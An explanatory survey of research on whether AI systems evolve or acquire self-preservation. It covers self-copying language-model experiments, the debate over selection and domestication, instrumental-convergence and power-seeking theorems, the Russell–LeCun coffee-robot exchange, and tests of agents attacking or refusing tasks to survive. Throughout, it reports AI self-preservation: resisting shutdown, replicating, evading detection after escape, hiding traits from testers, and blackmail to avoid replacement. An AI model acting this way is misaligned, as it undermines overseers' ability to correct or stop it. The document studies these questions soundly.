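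Robots that evolved in a building where they had to find their own power would be more likely to develop a drive to recharge than a desire to keep existing. If their owners later installed batteries that never ran down, the robots might still gather around the old chargers, just as people still crave sugar when they have plenty to eat.

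## Whether language models can reproduce and evolve

Tierra's self-copying programs were very short. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and even a small model has hundreds of millions of them. A model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent built on it may be able to copy the file that contains them and run the copy. Several research groups have reported agents doing this in tests.

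Copying the file is a form of reproduction, but as Hintze points out, it can't lead to evolution, because every copy is identical. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be more than a million after 20 days, but the newest would be no better at copying itself or escaping deletion than the first. If two different models were copying themselves, the faster one would become more common, but selection would stop once it had replaced the other, because all the remaining copies would be identical.

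Hintze therefore tested ways of reproducing in which the offspring can differ from the parent.

### A text that trains its own offspring

The first method follows von Neumann's scheme, in which a machine uses a description of itself twice. The model writes out a text, which Hintze calls its genome. Running this text as a program creates a new, untrained network and trains it on that same text. The new network learns to write out the text when prompted with "Let there be life!", and the cycle can start again. Mutations arise because a language model picks each character at random from the probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally picks a wrong one.

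The networks exist in a software environment called the box, which runs each program, prompts the trained network and collects its text. The box applies the same rules to every genome and does not determine what an offspring will be. It also keeps each program out of the others' folders, so no offspring can skip training by copying its parent's weights.

Hintze's simplest genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a network with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and collected 20 offspring texts from the model in each. The three generations had 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, and none of the other texts worked. In one, the file name "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", so the box couldn't find the trained network.

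Every mutation was fatal, so this lineage couldn't show whether mutations are inherited. Hintze added 1,027 characters of comments, which the models copy but the computer ignores when it runs the program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.". All 20 of that program's offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these genomes while working as Hintze's coding assistant. To see whether other models could do the same, Hintze gave 34 of them a description of the box. Five of the nine leading models wrote a genome whose offspring could reproduce, and so did two of the seven mid-sized models with published weights. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

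### What selection improved and what it ignored

To test selection, Hintze deliberately started a population of 100 networks from a poor copier, which made exact copies only 5.5 per cent of the time. Its genome included 48 lines that together determined settings such as the network's size and how fast it learned. A mutation in these lines changed the settings a little without breaking the program.

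Each network had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on its own training, and each offspring text used another 1 trillion, so the ancestor could produce 24 offspring. The box drew the next generation at random from all the networks' offspring. The population came close to extinction in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 networks could reproduce, but after 16 generations the share of exact copies had risen to 92 per cent.

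Two mutations caused the improvement. The first made the network slightly larger and increased the compute needed to train it, which reduced the number of offspring from 24 to 21. But 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second made the network learn faster, and 21 of its 25 offspring were exact copies.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources their training used, without considering whether their offspring worked. One mutant had ruined its own settings and hardly trained at all, so in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

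Hintze also selected a lineage for its ability to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A table of 64 letters in the genome controlled the catcher's movements. The genome trained each network to predict these letters with slight uncertainty, so about four of them changed in each offspring while the rest of the genome mostly stayed the same. At each step, Hintze continued with the best-scoring offspring that could itself reproduce. The ancestor handled 47.5 per cent of the blocks correctly, about as many as a random table would, and by step 107 the lineage had a perfect score. The same procedure improved the table equally fast without a language model, so the model contributed only by copying the table with occasional changes.

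Anything that was not selected for gradually deteriorated. One lineage carried a short story in its comments, and in 300 steps the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Another carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated and the network answered only 84 of the questions correctly. In the block-catching lineage, a mutation that doubled the computing power needed for each copy persisted because selection depended only on the score. If copying is inexact, a tendency such as obedience to people would also fade over many generations unless something selected for it.

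### Mutating the weights

In another set of experiments, each network wrote a program that copied the network's weights and changed a few at random, so the offspring did not have to be trained. Hintze ran 400 populations on the block-catching task, 100 at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Scores rose from 50 per cent to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent.

Most of the populations with the highest mutation rate died out, because mutations damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove the damaged networks. Twelve others survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly all their working networks, two extra characters in the line of the program that changed the weights had turned the rest of that line into a comment. These networks produced no defective offspring, so they took over, and evolution stopped. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving any offspring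 identical to its parent a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations run under that rule died out.

Living organisms can't lower their mutation rates to zero, partly because more accurate copying uses more resources, but a computer can copy a file perfectly using few resources. Hintze concludes that evolution among self-copying models may therefore limit itself by eliminating mutation. But the task in these experiments never changed. In a changing environment, a population that had stopped mutating might lose to one that could still adapt.

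### Teaching a larger model's offspring

All these networks were tiny and stored little information beyond their own genomes. For a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a general-purpose language model with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much to fit in a genome. So the parent instead generated a large amount of text, and its offspring, a new network, learned to predict each next token as the parent would.

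After training on about 1 billion tokens, the offspring could copy the genome well enough that most of its own offspring texts worked. General knowledge was harder to pass on. After 2 billion tokens, the offspring had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. For example, if guessing scored 25 per cent and the parent scored 55, the offspring would score about 35. More training would help, but Hintze's data can't show whether the offspring would ever match its parent.

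Producing this one inferior copy took about three days on a consumer graphics card. A population of 100, each trained on five times as much text, would take the same card about four and a half years. Qwen3-0.6B also couldn't write a genome, so Hintze had to train it to. The smallest model that wrote a working genome without such training has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

A capable model might do better to copy its weights exactly and then train the copy a little further on a collection of texts that it inherits and alters. This would take much less computation than training a model from scratch, and the changes could be passed on. Hintze suggests this method but didn't test it.

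The results come from a preprint by a single author, whose AI assistant ran the experiments. Some results depend on one population or lineage. Nearly all the networks were thousands of times smaller than models in everyday use, and the box supplied their computing power and ran their programs. Within those limits, the experiments show that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation and improve by selection. They give no evidence that any network represented its own survival or its offspring as a goal.

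### Selection by customers and competitors

People currently decide which language models to copy, but models don't need to reproduce themselves for selection to affect them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that under commercial and military competition, AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: they vary, some spread more widely than others, and new ones resemble old ones. Even models trained from scratch resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before.

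Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can occasionally profit by breaking the law. If companies copy whatever succeeds, agents like the second will spread. Hendrycks also expects companies to reduce supervision, because checking an agent's work looks wasteful after months without a mistake.

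His argument relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If new agents inherit the trait exactly, the equation is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.

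Let z be 1 for an agent that resists being switched off and 0 for one that doesn't, and suppose a company has equal numbers of each. If it makes three copies of every compliant agent and one of every resistant agent, the covariance is −0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the resistant share falls from 50 per cent to 25. Suppose instead that the company can't detect the resistance, and the resistant agents happen to get more work done. If it makes three copies of every resistant agent and two of every compliant one, the resistant share rises from 50 per cent to 60. The equation holds in both cases, so we can't predict which way the trait will go just from knowing that selection is happening.

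Hendrycks attributes self-preservation only partly to selection. He says many agents will develop it because they have to keep functioning to achieve their goals, the same reason the delivery robot has for staying on. Selection plays a role if companies then prefer such agents because they achieve more.

### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They think Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection: he shows that AI is subject to selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding by people, but then predicts traits typical of selection that nobody directs.

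Breeders have selected many breeds of dog for gentleness and obedience, and dogs that attack humans are often killed or prevented from breeding. Dogs in these breeds vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates, yet selection has made them less aggressive. On this view, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

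Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since breeders have selected some dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. People could select for self-preservation too. For example, a criminal who wants malicious software that is hard to remove has good reason to keep the versions that survive longest. Human control over copying therefore rules out a tendency to persist only if the people in control don't want one.

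Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards and accidents ruined reputations. But customers may not notice that an AI system conceals its mistakes, whereas everyone can see that a plane has crashed. They also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has many uses and its workings are hard to understand.

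A system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. But hiding can evolve without a motive. Avida programs evolved to hide their fast copying during Ofria's test, and fast copying still gave them an advantage outside it. Where people make all the copies, though, a hidden trait spreads only if it also makes the system more attractive to them or comes with another trait that does.

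### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Breeders selected traits that didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems harder to control.

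Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a good argument against the idea that ability automatically brings a wish to dominate, but a weaker one about control, because skill at chess only helps a program play chess. An agent skilled at programming and computer security would be better equipped to copy itself if it ever had a reason to.

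Researchers also disagree about whether selection by many separate users resembles breeding. Anyone can download and modify a model with published weights, and different users keep different versions. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals without a common plan, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. He seems right that people are still doing the selecting. But when many people select, a dangerous version is harder to remove, because someone else may want to keep it.

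*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, but we would expect ten failures in a million tasks. Boudry replies that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, although he and Friederich mention that some potato varieties unexpectedly proved poisonous.

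Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also argues that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. This is true of most single conversations, but less true of a product over several years. If a model wins customers by flattering them, its developer may well train the next version to behave similarly. This is still breeding, and it selects for flattery much more directly than for survival.

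Other biologists doubt that people and AI will remain separate enough for either comparison. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a proposal that the two could become a single evolutionary individual, much as separate organisms once combined to form complex cells. Selection could then favour people and AI systems that do well together, but only if each combination reproduced as a unit. At present, children don't inherit their parents' AI systems along with their genes.

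### How breeding could become undirected selection

A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. Boudry and Friederich say that for AI to do the same, systems must copy themselves without supervision and the copies must vary. An escaped model that copied only its weight file would meet the first requirement but not the second, so it wouldn't evolve, though it might still be a serious nuisance.

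An agent consists of more than its weights, however. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a whole deployed system for five properties:

- it can start new instances of itself
- it passes on prompts, memories, tools or code
- it has some way of changing what it passes on
- rewards, popularity or success at avoiding removal affect which versions last
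- it has access to outside resources such as web browsers and rented computers

Variation can therefore enter through an agent's files even if its weights never change. Suppose two copies of an escaped agent have identical weights, but one has added a note to its memory about which hosting companies are slow to close accounts. If it passes the note to its own copies, those copies will last longer on average, and useful notes could accumulate over generations. The OpenLife agents already rewrote such files but didn't reproduce.

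Some research systems come close to evolving independently of people, but do not yet do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programming agents, has a language model write a modified version of one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. By his and Friederich's criterion, these agents are domesticated. They would no longer be domesticated if they had to earn their own computing time and nobody decided which of them could continue.

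If agents began to evolve in the open, attempts to remove them could make them harder to remove. Suppose 1 in 10,000 has an inherited way of avoiding detection. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors of both kinds then multiply at the same rate. The ratio of evasive to ordinary agents grows 50-fold with each clean-up, so after three clean-ups about 93 per cent of the population is evasive. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance.

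Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents would probably be difficult to eradicate completely, and he supports banning their release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. But most computer viruses don't evolve by themselves, so that record is weak evidence of how fast evolving software would adapt.

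Systems that escaped human control also wouldn't necessarily undergo undirected selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors, much as breeders do. Their choices would then depend on the goals they already had. A system that aimed to pass on those goals could copy its weights exactly, and its descendants would keep whatever its developers had trained into it, including any obedience.

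## Self-preservation and copying as means to other goals

How a capable system treats its own survival depends on its goals, and in the simplest case a designer makes survival one of them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described an idealised agent of this kind. At each step it scores 1 if its program is still the original and 0 if something has changed it. It picks the actions it expects to bring the highest total score over a fixed number of future steps.

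This agent has some reason to explore, since knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, but it may stop too soon. Ring and Orseau imagine a world in which one of two actions makes the agent's program disappear for one step and then return. Once the agent considers such a world likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless.

The agent's score depends on a single program in a single place. A copy elsewhere would add nothing to the score, so the agent would make copies only if they helped protect the original. A designer who wanted the agent to multiply would have to include that in the objective too, perhaps by scoring the number of copies.

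### Survival goals that nobody intended

An agent can start to behave like a survival agent even if its designer gave it another goal. Ring and Orseau gave several imaginary agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its sensory input. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward through that input, so it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. If it averages a reward of 0.5 out of 1 from ordinary work, it will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

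From then on, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program, so it behaves exactly like the agent whose goal is to keep its program intact. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified case in which the agent already knows how its world works and the only program that could replace its own is one that sets the box to report zero.

An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't turn into a survival agent. It has no use for the box, because observations it has faked teach it nothing about the world. It still has to protect its program, but only as a means to learning, because a damaged program would learn less and an intact program that learned nothing would also score badly.

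The scale a designer chooses for rewards can also determine whether an agent avoids death or seeks it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run AIXI itself. AIXI assigns a probability to each observation it might make next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die and observe nothing more.

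AIXI's calculations treat death as a reward of zero at every later step. Suppose a machine would receive 0.6 per step for ten steps, a total of 6. Dying at the start would give it 0, so it avoids death. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the machine would instead receive −0.4 per step, a total of −4, and dying at once becomes its best option. In a task where every option lasts equally long, the subtraction would not change the best option, because every total would fall by the same amount. A designer who shifts the reward scale for convenience could therefore unintentionally change whether an agent avoids or seeks death.

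Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, instead of improving itself further. They accept that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, since it might, for example, do damage to provoke people into destroying it.

They also show that surviving can make an agent overconfident. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe and that its world kills it with a 10 per cent chance at each step. After surviving ten steps, it will put the chance of the dangerous world at about 26 per cent, even if that is the world it lives in, because the only evidence that could correct it is its own death. But it can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

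### The argument from other goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced agents would protect themselves even if their objectives did not include survival. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists self-protection among several "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example, developed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot would win no more games if a roboticist unplugged it, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its objective counts against murder.

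The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists, which creates "an instrumental reason for the agent to try to be around in the future". People usually value survival for its own sake too, but artificial agents needn't. His more general instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals are likely to share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources.

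Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word for self-preservation of this kind. We wouldn't normally say that someone has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so helps most people with whatever else they want. An agent might likewise resist being switched off as a step toward some other goal.

The argument applies only to an agent that has a goal concerning the future, expects to achieve more of that goal by continuing to exist, and can affect whether it continues. Some agents don't expect their survival to help. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro mentions the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, which he thinks few real systems will have. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a less contrived case. If two AI systems have the same goals, the less capable one may do best to destroy itself and leave everything to the other.

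Other agents can't affect whether they keep running. An ordinary chess program chooses only among legal moves, none of which protects its power cable. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) similarly objects that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the positions it searches. The objection holds for such programs, but not for one that plays chess by operating a computer, since that program could also change the computer's settings.

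The argument also assumes that an agent pursues its goals fairly consistently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected self-improving systems to become more consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. Bostrom doubted that this gives every agent a strong reason to remove its inconsistencies, since an agent loses little by keeping them if it never meets anyone able to exploit them.

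### When staying intact is worth the trouble

Even an agent that meets all these conditions has to weigh survival against what it gives up to survive. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step but has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each one. It can remove the risk by spending the first step on maintenance, which earns nothing.

With maintenance, the machine earns n − 1 points over n steps. Without it, the machine is still working at the second step with a probability of 0.9, at the third with a probability of 0.81, and so on, so it expects to earn

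1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Steps | With maintenance | Without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.69 |
| 20 | 19 | 8.78 |

A machine with five steps to go should therefore skip the maintenance, and one with six or more should do it. If the risk of breakdown were 1 per cent instead of 10, maintenance would be worthwhile only with 15 or more steps to go. If a machine runs indefinitely but gives later rewards less weight, then at a breakdown risk of 10 per cent it should do the maintenance only if each reward counts for at least about 76 per cent as much as the one before.

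Only the machine's time horizon and the size of the risk differ between these cases. Its objective stays the same, and it has no feelings about breaking down. Developers could therefore weaken an agent's instrumental reason to survive by giving it short tasks, although this may not remove that reason completely. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting them to become slightly more certain that there are 32, and it has to keep running to do so. Without a penalty for the extra checks, or anything better to do, it would never stop counting.

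### What the theorems about power prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues tried to make the "wide range" of goals in Bostrom's thesis precise. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models that specify an agent's possible states, the actions available in each and where those actions lead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule earns more reward.

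Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on it can settle permanently in any one of three states, A, B or C. If shutdown has a reward of 9 and the other states have rewards of 2, 5 and 7, the optimal policy is to shut down. But if we swap the 9 with any of the other three rewards, the optimal policy is to stay on. When one state has the highest reward and we choose the rewards without favouring any state, that state is equally likely to be any of the four, so staying on is optimal three times out of four. With 99 states to settle in instead of three, it is optimal 99 times out of 100.

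Turner and colleagues generalised this kind of symmetry. They proved that, in environments with the right symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most ways of rearranging the rewards. This includes staying on when shutdown would close off the alternatives.

The result depends on those symmetries, and seeking power isn't always the best way to reach a goal. Turner and colleagues measured a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is more likely to be optimal.

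The theorem also counts sets of rewards but doesn't show which ones developers will choose. A company that wants its robot to shut down on request won't pick rewards at random. If it gives shutdown the highest reward, the optimal policy is to shut down. The count depends on treating "off" as one state. If an agent's reward depends on what people do after they switch it off, many outcomes are possible whether it stays on or is switched off.

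Real systems are rarely optimal, either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result to any method of choosing, optimal or not, that we can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. Training may be such a method, because changing the reward changes what the trained system does. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), trained systems tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward used in training. But a system that had merely learned habits that earned reward in training might do nothing to protect itself where those habits didn't apply.

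### How far the reason carries

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices become more likely if an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other goals Bostrom called convergent, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

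To illustrate the bias against chance, suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each of the four outcomes at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias. This bias is small, and it needn't favour survival, since shutting down may leave no more to chance than carrying on. The bias towards future choices does favour carrying on, for the same reason as in the earlier example with states A, B and C. But if the agent has to choose now between shutting down and doing one fixed job, and its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either.

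Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, a research program could keep running on a small computer, or accept being shut down so that a well-funded laboratory could continue its project. Which option gives it more influence over the future depends on what it wants from the project. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives.

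A related difficulty is deciding what to compare survival with. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support its conclusions about danger. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. A delivery robot's staying on would then make delivery more likely than shutting down if nobody would replace the robot, but not if its owner would bring in a faster one.

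Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad also question whether agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that certain means, such as power, would make many goals more likely to be achieved, and that agents will therefore pursue those means. Agents have several goals, and they don't always sacrifice all the others to one. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that artificial agents care so little about everything else that they would disempower humanity to gain power.

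Suppose a robot expects to earn 10 points from the rest of its round but would lose 50 for obstructing a technician. It has an instrumental reason to stay on, but it still lets the technician switch it off. Omohundro could agree, since the drives he describes are tendencies that designers can counteract, and his chess robot is dangerous only because chess is its sole objective. The disagreement is about how often real agents will have other goals strong enough to restrain them.

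The objection is weaker against self-preservation than against taking over the world. Seizing power from humanity would damage almost anything else an agent cared about, but moving a file or delaying a shutdown might conflict with very little. So an agent with many goals could protect itself in small ways without wanting to rule anyone.

### Copying as a means

The same reasoning can lead an agent to copy itself, and Omohundro gave two reasons. A robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible can win more if copies of it play at the same time. Copying also makes the agent more likely to survive, particularly if the copies are far apart, because a fire or a power cut is unlikely to destroy all of them. Omohundro had already written in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that the drive for self-preservation encourages replication.

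Copying can also replace self-preservation. If an exact copy elsewhere will carry on the work, an agent loses little when someone switches off the original. Bostrom therefore thought that software agents might care little about preserving any particular body or running program, and more about preserving their goals. Omohundro expected each copy to protect itself anyway, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

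Copies don't help with every goal. A robot with one parcel to deliver won't deliver it any faster by making a hundred copies of itself, and each copy uses electricity and computing time. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent that sends out a self-copying spacecraft, which could settle much of the universe after a single successful launch. He adds that an agent might have no reason to expand if it lacked technology that could do this with so few resources, or if rivals had already taken everything within reach.

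An exact copy can also be a rival if a robot's goal refers to the robot itself. For example, if the goal is that *it* should win the chess championship, its copy will aim to win it instead. The two can cooperate if their goal is only that somebody deliver the parcels, since it doesn't matter which of them does it.

A copy with different goals can be worse than no copy. Suppose a task is worth 100 points to an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed before finishing it, so it expects 90 points. A faithful copy with the same independent risk raises the chance of success to 99 per cent, a gain of 9 points. But if a copying error gives the copy different goals and it ruins the task, the agent loses the 90 points it expected. Making the copy is worthwhile only if the chance of such an error is below 1 in 11.

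An agent that copies itself for instrumental reasons therefore has good reason to make its copies exact. Omohundro expected such agents to store their data with error detection, which would remove the random changes that natural selection depends on. Trifonov's definition requires self-reproduction *with variations*, and this argument gives a reason only for the reproduction. The agent might deliberately give some copies different skills, such as planning or repair, but it would want them all to have the same goal.

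This conclusion assumes that an agent has reason to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that assumption in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the necessary means to it. Before the change, the agent may have been doing all that the goal required, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. One reply is that an agent choosing by its present goals can foresee that the change will lead to less of what it wants. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the problem doesn't arise in the same way for copying, because the original still has its goal after making a faulty copy and can see the copy working against it.

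### LeCun, Zador and Russell

In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published a short article called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people and other animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those desires, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce them. They concluded that machines, which haven't evolved this way, would have such desires only if somebody built them in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in a discussion on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces in full.

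Russell described a Markov decision process in which a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off while it is fetching the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the human would interfere. Russell concluded that the robot needs "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

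LeCun and Zador's point about evolution is a reason to doubt that machines will value survival for its own sake. Russell didn't claim that they would, and the point doesn't contradict any premise of his argument. It would count against him only if evolution were the sole source of self-protective behaviour, and his robot is a counterexample to that.

LeCun replied more directly in the discussion. He said that the robot would lose its interest in self-preservation once it had delivered the coffee, so people could then turn it off. The maintenance example supports him, since a machine with only a few steps left has little reason to protect itself. But the robot would still have a reason to resist being switched off on its way to the coffee machine. LeCun also said that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Here he accepts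 that the robot has a reason to stay on but denies that this reason will prevail. He also questioned whether the machine could protect itself, because people could build a second, specialised machine to disable it.

Russell's mathematics is correct, but his "however small" holds only if pressing the button carries no penalty. If the chance of interference is 1 in 1,000 and the coffee is worth 1 point, pressing the button gains the robot 0.001. A penalty of 0.01 would be enough to deter it. If the chance of interference rose above 1 in 100, the same penalty would be too small. Designers would also have to anticipate the button and every other way of stopping the human, and Russell doubts that people can specify objectives so completely.

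*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* criticizes both sides for arguing about whether machines would seek power instead of how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal. For Russell's robot, we can answer that question by comparing the penalty with the gain. Nobody writes a list of penalties for a language model, so researchers have to work out from its behaviour how much it would give up to stay on.

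## What trained models do when their continuation is at stake

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how agents based on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behaved in a simulated world where they could starve.

The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and a piece of food supplied 50. An agent died when its energy ran out. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

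### Hunger, attack and poison

Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to when food was plentiful, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami ran this experiment with only one model because the growing population made it expensive. However, the prompt told the agents they could reproduce, and a model with no task may simply try the available actions. Giving the same action a neutral name would have been a useful control.

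In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere, so an attack could only postpone death. Agents based on GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

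All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in only one trial. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the experiment included smaller models from both families.

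In another test, the agents' task was to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied in every trial. The researchers then put poison in the way and warned the agents that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of these trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

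Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But even the three models that always complied advanced only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that foresaw this would have lost nothing by staying out of the poison, because it could not have completed the task either way.

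They attribute the behaviour to reasoning patterns the models learned from human writing. Masumori and colleagues later cited the experiment as a reason to expect self-preservation from OpenLife's budgeted agents.

### Threats of dismissal and replacement

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which models from several developers worked as agents in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

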